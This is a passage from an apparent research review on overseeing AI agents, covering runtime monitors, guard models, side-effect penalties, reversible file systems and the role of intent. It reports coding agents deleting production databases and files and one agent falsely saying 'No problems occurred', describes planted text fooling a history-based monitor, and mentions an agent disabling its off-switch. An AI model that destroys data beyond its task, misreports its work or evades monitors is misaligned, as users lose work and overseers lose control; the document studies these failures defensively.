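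They also describe violations that a monitor detects too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program, the program signals that it has finished, and the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can detect the breach, but by then two programs have the resource at once. To intervene correctly at the signal, the monitor would have had to predict whether the first program would ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can predict that for every program.

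### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions as well as stop them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can report success to the program for each request while holding the requests back. When the held requests form an acceptable sequence, it releases them all. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

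This is enough to enforce any rule that a monitor can check on finite runs, that allows doing nothing, and that is what Ligatti and colleagues call a renewal property. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor can enforce that rule by holding back every action until the audit request arrives.

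Other liveness properties do not qualify. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. If it runs forever, it may close every file, but after the first step at least one file is always open. A monitor that waited until all files were closed would hold back every action forever.

A monitor can delay the effects of some of an agent's actions until it has checked them. Tether, for example, runs each shell command in a temporary copy of the file system, records what the command does, and intercepts its network requests. It applies the changes to the real files only if the policy permits everything it observed. But Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

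### Gates on irreversible actions

Ray starts from that limitation. In this model, nothing a gate allows can be taken back. The gate must never let a violation through or interfere with a run that complies with the rule. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise, excluding rules that no run could satisfy.

The proof repeats the two-cases test at every step. Suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x breaks it, even though every finite beginning of x could still have continued into an acceptable run. Now let an agent propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, the history and the proposed action match the beginning of some acceptable run. The gate must not interfere with acceptable runs, so it has to allow each action, and therefore all of x. This remains true even if the gate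 can decide partly at random or substitute other actions.

A gate that can only allow or block payments cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If it blocks the first payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money will already have been sent. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only where payments can wait.

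The company could avoid the problem by requiring a confirmation before every payment instead of after it. A payment with no earlier confirmation then breaks the rule at a definite step, and the gate can block it. Many duties that look unenforceable may have a similar substitute, though it is a different rule and may be inconvenient when confirmations are slow.

The theorem also depends on the gate having correct information about everything its rules refer to. A counter can supply the day's total, but a fallible judge must decide whether an email contains personal data, a case Ray treats separately.

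### When nobody can check the rules

A company with hundreds of rules will want software to check them for mistakes. One basic mistake is a rule that can never block anything, perhaps because its conditions contradict one another. Ray proves that no program can detect every such rule if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero.

Two counters of this kind are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action only if a certain program halts. Software that could always determine whether a rule would ever block anything could then also determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing showed is impossible. Applying the rule is still easy, since the gate only has to update its counters at each step, but knowing beforehand what the rule will do is difficult.

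The transfer cap avoids this difficulty. Its counters only go up, the gate compares each one only with a fixed number, and a payment to one recipient does not affect the total for another. For rules limited in this way, Ray shows that software can decide whether a violation is possible using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although it may take a long time. The software can treat all totals above the cap as the same, and because recipients do not affect one another, it needs to follow only one of them. Rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access" are also within these limits, but a cap that let refunds reduce the day's total would not be.

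Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary for a different question, whether a monitor could enforce a given rule at all. Software can always determine this for rules that a finite-state machine can express, but not always for rules written as context-free languages, which can describe nesting of unlimited depth.

The gate's memory requirement is less of a problem. Schneider noted that some safety properties require a record that grows without limit, but expected practical policies to need little storage. To enforce the cap, the gate stores one number per recipient per day. A language model used as a guard has a harder task, because it has to find the relevant facts in a long text log.

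### Rules about several possible runs

An overseer cannot check some rules even with the complete trajectory. Suppose an agent negotiating a purchase knows that its client would pay up to 1,000 euros and must not reveal this limit. It offers 900. If it would have offered 900 whatever the limit was, the seller learns nothing about the limit from the offer. If it always offers 90% of the limit, a seller who knows this can work out the exact figure. Both agents produce the same trajectory when the limit is 1,000, so to tell them apart, an overseer has to know what each would have offered with a different limit.

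Rules of this kind get their name from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). An ordinary property is a set of runs, so each run satisfies or violates it individually. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so a system's whole collection of possible runs satisfies or violates it. The paper's examples are secure information flow and service level agreements, which may promise a certain average response time.

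Forbidding some of a system's runs never makes it violate a safety property that it already satisfies. As Schneider points out, the same is not true of information flow, which is a hyperproperty. If the agent picks its offers at random from a wide range and ignores the client's limit, its offers reveal nothing about that limit. Adding a gate that blocks only offers above the limit, as the client would want, causes a leak, because a seller who knows about the gate can infer from an offer of 1,500 that the client would pay at least 1,500.

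One way around the problem is to withhold the information. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence must stay secret. A monitor cannot enforce the rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. But an administrator can alter the program so that its directory listings leave the file out. The program then has no information about the file to reveal, so nobody has to work out whether it would have done so.

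The other way is to enforce a stricter rule about single runs. A ban on sending anything after reading the secret would prevent the leak, but it would also block many harmless messages. Tether's labels are a less drastic version of such a rule. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. Sistla and colleagues tested it on two sets of recorded coding tasks. Among the runs whose effects it could trace, it blocked every attack, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Those figures exclude attacks that worked through databases or background programs, and attacks whose harm lay only in the meaning of what the agent wrote.

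### Training guards to step in at the right time

Labels and counters need someone to write the rule. Other researchers instead train a language model, called a guard, to judge safety from the history. Zheng and colleagues train theirs on safe and unsafe runs that share a history. They generate two safe versions of each unsafe run. In one, the agent declines the risky step, and in the other, it identifies the risk and finishes the task safely.

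The resulting guard, StepGuard, has four billion parameters. It judged 84.8% of proposed actions correctly, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Both scored 83.0% on finished trajectories. When Zheng and colleagues put StepGuard in front of a working agent in two test environments, the success rate of attacks fell by 77.3%, and the agent's score on its ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points.

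An early version of the guard blocked too much. Zheng and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight in training to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. Its accuracy on the two classes then differed by 8 points, compared with 13 under ordinary reinforcement learning.

These results are only indirect evidence for the trajectory view. Within each training group, the history is the same and the actions differ, so a guard might often tell safe actions from unsafe ones without seeing the history. A more direct test would hold the action fixed and change the history, as in Tether's two uploads. Ray ran a similar paired test, changing only the source of the instruction.

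A guard that reads the history also has to decide when to intervene. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent is preparing an authorised report from personal records. Reading the records is part of the job, so a guard should not stop the agent there. The first sign of trouble might be a request to share the report with an unknown outsider. The agent violates the policy when it gives the outsider access to the folder, but the data are still safe until it sends the link.

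At each step the guard can let the agent continue, pause to ask for clarification, or stop the action. Gu and colleagues score its choice as follows:

| Point in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Violating step, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, with time left | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
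| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The guard's training compares only responses to the same proposed action after the same history. Giving the guard one reward for the whole run would bring back the credit-assignment problem that MONA avoids. So even a guard that needs the trajectory as evidence may learn best from verdicts on single steps.

To reduce false alarms, the guard writes rules that explain why a recurring kind of alarm was mistaken. Gu and colleagues keep a rule only if it dismisses at least half of a sample of those alarms and none of the known violations used to test it. Over five benchmarks, their four-billion-parameter guard scored 53.0 on Youden's J, which is the percentage of violations caught minus the percentage of safe cases wrongly flagged. That is higher than the 46.2 scored by an earlier open-source guard, but still far below a perfect score of 100. Another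 language model made the training labels with hindsight, by placing the three points on recorded runs, whereas a guard in use has to judge whether this is the last chance without seeing what the agent will do next.

### Replaying recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues wrote five explicit rules about an agent's history and tested them by running other researchers' published logs through monitors, including an existing program called MonPoly. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, turning off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

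The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 multi-step attacks in the STAC collection. They flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in another collection, AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of its 123 harmless runs. Because of these false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules more suitable for choosing runs for human review than for blocking actions.

The headline figures are a weak test of the trajectory view. In AgentDojo the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so no run contains an approval. The rules therefore fired on every action of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent has to ask before changing anything. There, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to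 measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

Checking a transfer against the run's history can reduce false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a harmless run and a hijacked one may both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction records in the harmless run, but only in text planted by an attacker in the hijacked one. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee is missing from the earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though the comparison included only 25 such runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Over 700 harmless banking runs by many models, it removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags.

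A monitor that relies on history gives attackers a new target. When the researchers planted text that imitated a trusted record, the monitor accepted the attacker's details in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then made the monitor accept details only from the results of lookups the agent itself had made. The attack's success rate fell to zero, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms, although an attacker who controlled the source of the lookup could still fool the monitor.

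Warnings often came late. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, but typically only one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, and in the rest none fired. In STAC, where the harm comes at the end of each attack, 61.5% of attacks triggered a rule only at the last step, which a gate could still have blocked.

Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection of 571 records labelled safe or unsafe. Their rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than chance. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as misinformation, bad advice or leaked private details. The rules depended on the type and order of the agent's calls, which can be the same whether a message is true or false.

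## The case for judging results in the world, with non-destruction as the test

An agent's log can also look the same whether or not the user has lost anything. On the results view, the overseer should therefore judge what the agent's actions changed. People who want an agent to destroy nothing care about commands only because of what commands do to their files, databases and backups.

The case for judging results is strongest where the text of a command is a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission.) In 52 of the reports, one cause was a filter that checked the command's text but didn't catch its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop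 `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, and `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Like the filters, the agents often missed the problem. In 68% of the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People post such reports when something goes badly, so the collection is good evidence of how agents destroy things but not of how often they do.

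### One command in two repositories

The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to their last committed version. Suppose an agent gets confused and runs it to start over. If nobody has changed anything since the last commit, the command does nothing. But if the user has spent the morning editing three files without committing or staging the changes, the command erases that work, and Git has no copy of it.

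Git prints the same line in both cases, naming the commit the project is now at. As with the deleted branches, a reader can't tell from the command or the log whether the user lost anything, unless the agent happened to check first.

A bigger problem for the results view is that the final state doesn't show whether a reset destroyed anything. Both repositories end up with exactly the files in the last commit, so an overseer who arrives afterwards sees no sign of lost work in either. The overseer has to know what was there before. The harmless command `git status` lists the uncommitted changes, which is why Anthropic now shows that information to Claude Code's classifier before a reset.

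### When destruction becomes visible

Some destructive acts are evident from the command. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not escape the character, so the shell read it as the user's home directory. Anyone who knows the shell can see the danger in `rm -rf ~`. The directory might be empty, but a filter that always blocks the command will rarely interfere with legitimate work.

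The harm done by other acts, such as the reset, depends on the current state. Deleting a folder may be harmless if a backup exists and disastrous if a colleague is using it, or if its name is a link to something else. These facts are already true when the agent proposes the command, so an overseer with access can look them up.

Some harm appears only later. If a household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, comparing the kitchen just before and just after it leaves would show no damage, because nothing has burnt yet. In the reports that said when users noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed late and 8% did not notice at all, typically because someone had silently stolen their passwords. To catch this kind of harm, the overseer needs to forecast an action's later effects as well as inspect its immediate results.

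### Measuring a side effect

Before language-model agents existed, researchers in reinforcement learning tried to penalise destruction without listing everything worth keeping. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed counting the situations that an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

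R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, the maximum is over the agent's possible ways of acting, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The penalty for ending up in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in the set S of possible states. The agent receives its task reward minus β times this penalty, and β sets how much side effects matter.

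Take a tiny world that contains one report and room for one backup. It has four states: both exist, only the report exists, only the backup exists, or neither does. The agent can copy whichever exists to recreate the other, and can delete either. From each of the first three states it can get to all four. Once both are gone, it is stuck. With γ = 1 and doing nothing as the baseline, deleting the report scores as follows:

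| Before | After | States put out of reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | Neither | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Report and backup | Backup only | 0 of 4 | 0 |

If freeing the disk space earns a reward of 1 and β is 2, the deletion is worth −0.5 without a backup and 1 with one. An agent without a backup does best to make one first. Setting γ to 0.9 changes the penalties to about 0.68 and 0.05, because the short time needed to restore the report now counts.

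Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, asked how an action changes what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's adjusted reward are

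PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to publish the report, run a program and store videos, and that an agent that does nothing could still earn 10, 6 and 4 points on them. Deleting the only copy of the report changes these values to 0, 6 and 5, so the scaled penalty is (10 + 0 + 1)/20 = 0.55. If a backup exists, the values after deletion are 9, 6 and 5, and the penalty is 0.10. With λ = 2 and a task reward of 1, the deletion scores −0.1 without a backup and 0.8 with one.

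The extra room for videos counts against the agent because the formula penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues designed it this way because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps all its goals attainable, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble anything people want. In the team's small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals could be enough to make the agent careful.

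### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and the obvious choices can make an agent behave badly. Krakovna and colleagues built a miniature sushi restaurant in which a customer eats whatever reaches the end of a conveyor belt. When they compared each state with the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, since that would have been irreversible. They then compared each state with a world in which the agent had never acted. In another test, using this second baseline, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would also have broken if the agent had never acted.

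A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The comparison then has to run forward in time to catch delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can disable its off-switch, with "stay on" as its one auxiliary goal. At their usual settings, disabling the switch is worth 250 points on that goal, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch afterwards, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison instead follows the waiting agent until it shuts down, the penalty is about 250.

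Krakovna and colleagues point out that this baseline still misses some side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it on the seats while driving.

Once a baseline is chosen, either measure can score a single action by its effects on the world, and a gate could use that score to allow or block the action. Computing the score requires a model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues relied on a perfect simulator to find out what doing nothing would lead to, and nobody has such a simulator for a company's servers. They also computed reachability between every pair of states, and said that the exact measure was intractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

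### Replacing the world model with overseers

The arithmetic has since moved to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

Here q_i is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The system picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is how much the agent itself favours the action. After each step it adjusts λ:

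λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the harm rate that the operator will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel out one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run harm rate settles at or below α, provided that the default is always harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

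They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for lying, stealing, injuring people and other wrongs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without oversight to 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average game score fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the average score was 39.5.

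The method no longer needs a model of the world, but because it also doesn't measure the world, the penalty won't reflect a missing backup unless an overseer knows about it. The controller also learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati say that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a company with a single production database has no long run over which to average the harm.

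### Checking the state before acting

An agent can instead find out the facts it lacks. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a controller that in effect runs the two-cases test while the agent works. It lists the possible worlds that fit the evidence, scores how poorly each one fits, and discards those above a cutoff. The cutoff is chosen using past cases with known answers, so that the true world stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α. The controller allows an action only if it is safe in every remaining world.

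If no action passes, the controller chooses a probe that it predicts will rule out the possible worlds that prevent an action from passing. A probe is a query that uses few resources and has little or no side effect. If no probe is worth running, the controller waits, asks a person or gives up.

In their example, a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and send a note when it has finished. The agent's memory lists the folder `/work/run/latest` as disposable and supplies an address for the note. This evidence fits three possible worlds: the memory is right, the folder's name now leads to shared results, or the address is out of date or was planted by an attacker. Deleting is unsafe in the second world and sending is unsafe in the third, so the controller allows neither. Checking who owns the folder and whether it is a link establishes whether deleting is safe, and looking up the address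 establishes whether sending is safe. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not resolve either question.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the idea in a simulator, with α set to 5%:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% |

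The full system averaged only 0.55 probes per task. Most of the improvement came from running any check at all, since even a randomly chosen one removed nearly nine in ten unsafe actions. But the simulator used no language model, each task had only three to six possible worlds, and every probe returned a correct answer.

The guarantee also depends on the true world being on the original list. If it is missing with probability β, the bound on unsafe actions rises from α to α + β. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of about 10% of tasks, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. This could well be the main weakness in real systems, because an agent will not check for a danger that is not on its list.

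### Predicting harm that has not happened yet

Checking the present state cannot show that a robot is about to forget the stove. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by learning from earlier runs how situations tend to develop. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes, and counts how often each state follows another. In the paper's example, 184 recorded transitions began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%.

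These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach a state marked as unsafe, and it steps in when that probability falls below a threshold θ. If θ is 0.9 and the robot starts to leave the kitchen with an estimated 0.86 probability of staying safe, ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt. It can also be set to stop the robot.

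Wang and colleagues tried both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well behind the frontier:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The robot burned very little under the strictest setting, but the last column shows that it also hardly did anything, which would itself limit the damage. Warnings gave a better tradeoff, perhaps because the robot could turn the stove off and carry on.

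In a driving simulator, ProbGuard's results were sensitive to the threshold θ. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and still warned of some violations more than 15 seconds ahead. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of the safe drives, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, whereas the formal guarantee for the household tasks would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. ProbGuard's estimates are therefore better treated as rough warnings than as real probabilities. Prediction also fails if the chosen facts leave out something that matters, such as a pan of oil on the stove.

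### Grading the state an agent leaves behind

An overseer can test an agent by waiting until it finishes and inspecting the result. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench compares the final database with the one that should exist if the request was handled correctly. Zhong and colleagues similarly check whether the folder an agent leaves behind has the expected files, contents and permissions. The agent may take any route to the result, but it fails if a required file is missing, however confident its closing message is.

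How much destruction such a test catches depends on how much of the state it compares. Comparing the whole database will reveal a stray deletion in it, but many coding benchmarks check only whether the requested change works. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed the agent.

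Qu and colleagues therefore define an overeager action partly by its effects. The action must go beyond what the user authorised, and it must either change something or read from a location on a list of sensitive ones. Sensitive reads count because an agent can steal a password without changing any files. To detect both changes and reads, they compare snapshots of the files from before and after the run and log the agent's tool calls.

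Final-state grading also rewards luck. If the repository happens to be clean, an agent that runs `git reset --hard` without looking gets the same full marks as one that checked first. If every test starts from a clean repository, the tests never expose the careless habit. Testers can fix this by planting something the agent could destroy, as Qu and colleagues do, but the grade still records what happened in one environment and is only indirect evidence of what the agent would do in another.

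### Two deleted databases

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025. A command that empties a database can look the same whether the database is a scratch copy or a live system. To tell which it was, someone had to check what system the database served and how many records it held before the command ran. Both checks are quick queries that change nothing.

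More details are public about PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, where changes are tested. It used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This also deleted the production database. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a news report, says that the agent deleted the volume to fix a credential mismatch.

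Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports, from the founder's account, that a single call deleted the database in nine seconds and that Railway's system wiped the backups with it. Looking up what the volume was for would have revealed the danger. Checking whether a backup existed might have made matters worse, because one did, and the useful check was whether it would survive the deletion. In the example of the report and its backup, this call moves directly from "both exist" to "neither exists", and the penalty is 0.75 instead of 0.

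Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but it restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Under such a delay, the same call would have been only a nuisance, because an overseer who noticed it the next morning could still have stopped the deletion.

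### Making mistakes reversible

If an agent's changes stay provisional, the overseer can inspect their real effects and still reverse them. This answers the most obvious objection to judging results, that they have already happened by the time anyone can see them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle, YoloFS, which holds every change the agent makes in a separate store until the user accepts it. The agent cannot accept its own changes. After each command, it receives a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot.

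The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The user could still reject these changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them. But the projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A user with a thousand changes to review might accept a destructive one along with the rest.

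Reversibility also helps with the complaint that penalising change penalises useful work. Turner's agents never finished their task when λ was above 1, because finishing ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati found a milder form of the problem with a coding agent that sometimes put security holes in its most thorough solutions. Limiting these holes to 5% cut the share of problems solved from 29.0% to 14.3%, while always choosing the most cautious solution would have solved 12.0%. YoloFS doesn't have to discourage change, because it lets the agent work and the user decides at the end. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and interrupted the user less than half as often.

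Ordinary backups and sandboxes give weaker protection than people may assume. Among reports of agent damage that recorded whether the user could recover, the damage was easy to repair in 31%, took considerable effort to repair in 29%, and was partly or wholly permanent in 40%. Git protects only the files it tracks, and it keeps their history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Sandboxes confine an agent to certain files but don't protect those files from it. They also often block legitimate work such as running tests, so users switch them off.

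The objection that harm can lie outside the measured state is harder to answer. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it cannot undo the leak of a password, and 17% of the harmful operations in the reports were leaks. Zhong and colleagues therefore have YoloFS prompt the user by default before a command reads anything in the home directory. The prompt concerns the file the command is trying to open, even if the command's text never mentions it.

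## The case for judging intent

A prompt that stops an agent from opening a password file works regardless of why the agent wanted the password, but the user still doesn't know what the agent will do later. The agent may have come across the file while searching for a setting, or it may have been looking for a way into a system it wasn't supposed to use. On the intent view, the overseer most needs to know which of these the agent was doing.

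### Accident, mistake or betrayal

Suppose again that an agent deletes `search-test`, which held three weeks of a colleague's work. It may have mistyped the name of another branch, believed that the main branch already contained the work, or wanted the work gone. The command and the loss are the same in each case, but the agent's likely future behavior differs. An agent that mistypes will occasionally do so again. An agent with a false belief will probably stop once somebody shows it how to check. Teaching an agent that wanted the work gone to check would only help it find unmerged work to delete, and it may well try again when nobody is looking.

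Everyday rules often take intent into account. The forum post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* gives the example of a host who forbids guests to destroy things on purpose. A guest who breaks a glass by accident doesn't violate this rule.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun, discussed in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), show why an agent's reason for acting matters for predicting its behavior. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Researchers trained one agent only on levels like this and another on levels with the coin in various places. When they put the coin directly in front of the first agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The second agent changed course to get the coin. The first agent had learned to reach the end of the level, which its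 successes on ordinary levels could not have revealed.

On those ordinary levels, though, the first agent's record was enough to predict how it would do next time. An overseer needs to know an agent's reasons mainly to predict what it will do when conditions change.

### Does intention make an act wrong?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent's intention affects what it may do, or only what others should think of it. The doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas, is the traditional view that intention affects both. Under the doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The good must be important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require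 the agent to minimize the harm.

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) describes two bombers fighting for a just cause. Each drops the same bombs on a military facility and destroys the children's hospital next to it. One wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The other wants to kill the children to terrify the enemy into surrender, and bombs the facility because the explosion will be big enough to kill them. Under the doctrine of double effect, the first may be acting permissibly, but the second is not.

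It is often hard to tell whether an agent intends a harm or only something very close to it. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, therefore asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm itself does not. He argued that such choices are harder to justify because they presume that the victim is "available for one's purposes". They can still be permissible, but they need a greater benefit to offset the harm. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* later defended a secular version of the doctrine of double effect along the same lines.

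In an objection that McMahan quotes, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may drop the bombs, and whose advisers answer that it depends on what he would be intending. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She argues that the pilot should look at the facility, the hospital and the war, and that his own state of mind is irrelevant. She makes a similar argument about a doctor who gives a dying patient the only drug that will relieve the pain, knowing that it will also kill, and relishes the death. In her view, the doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

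In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon explains why intention seems to matter more than it does. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, people can fairly criticise his reasoning as greedy, but the act is wrong because he promised. Likewise, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not the kind of military objective that can justify deadly force. A raid on a munitions plant that also kills civilians is permissible if destroying the plant justifies it, whatever the pilot hopes the deaths will achieve.

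McMahan defends the doctrine by saying that a terror bomber who asks for advice might be asking whether he may drop the bombs for his particular reason, and the answer is no. FitzPatrick also defends it in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003), arguing that Thomson's objection misunderstands the role of intention in the doctrine. He reformulates the doctrine by distinguishing types of act from particular instances.

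Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, gives a different kind of case. Purely to humiliate you, someone truthfully tells your friends that you were thrown out of a talent contest in the first round. The intention is part of the act, and Lillehammer sees no need for a deeper explanation of why it is wrong. This seems a stronger example than the bombers because it is hard to describe the wrong without mentioning the intention.

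### What the dispute means for a test of actions

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a gate with the relevant facts about the world can check whether an action is permissible without information about the agent's intent. But two actions with the same content and effects can differ in permissibility if Quinn is right. Neither the action nor the world state would then be enough to determine permissibility under the two-cases test.

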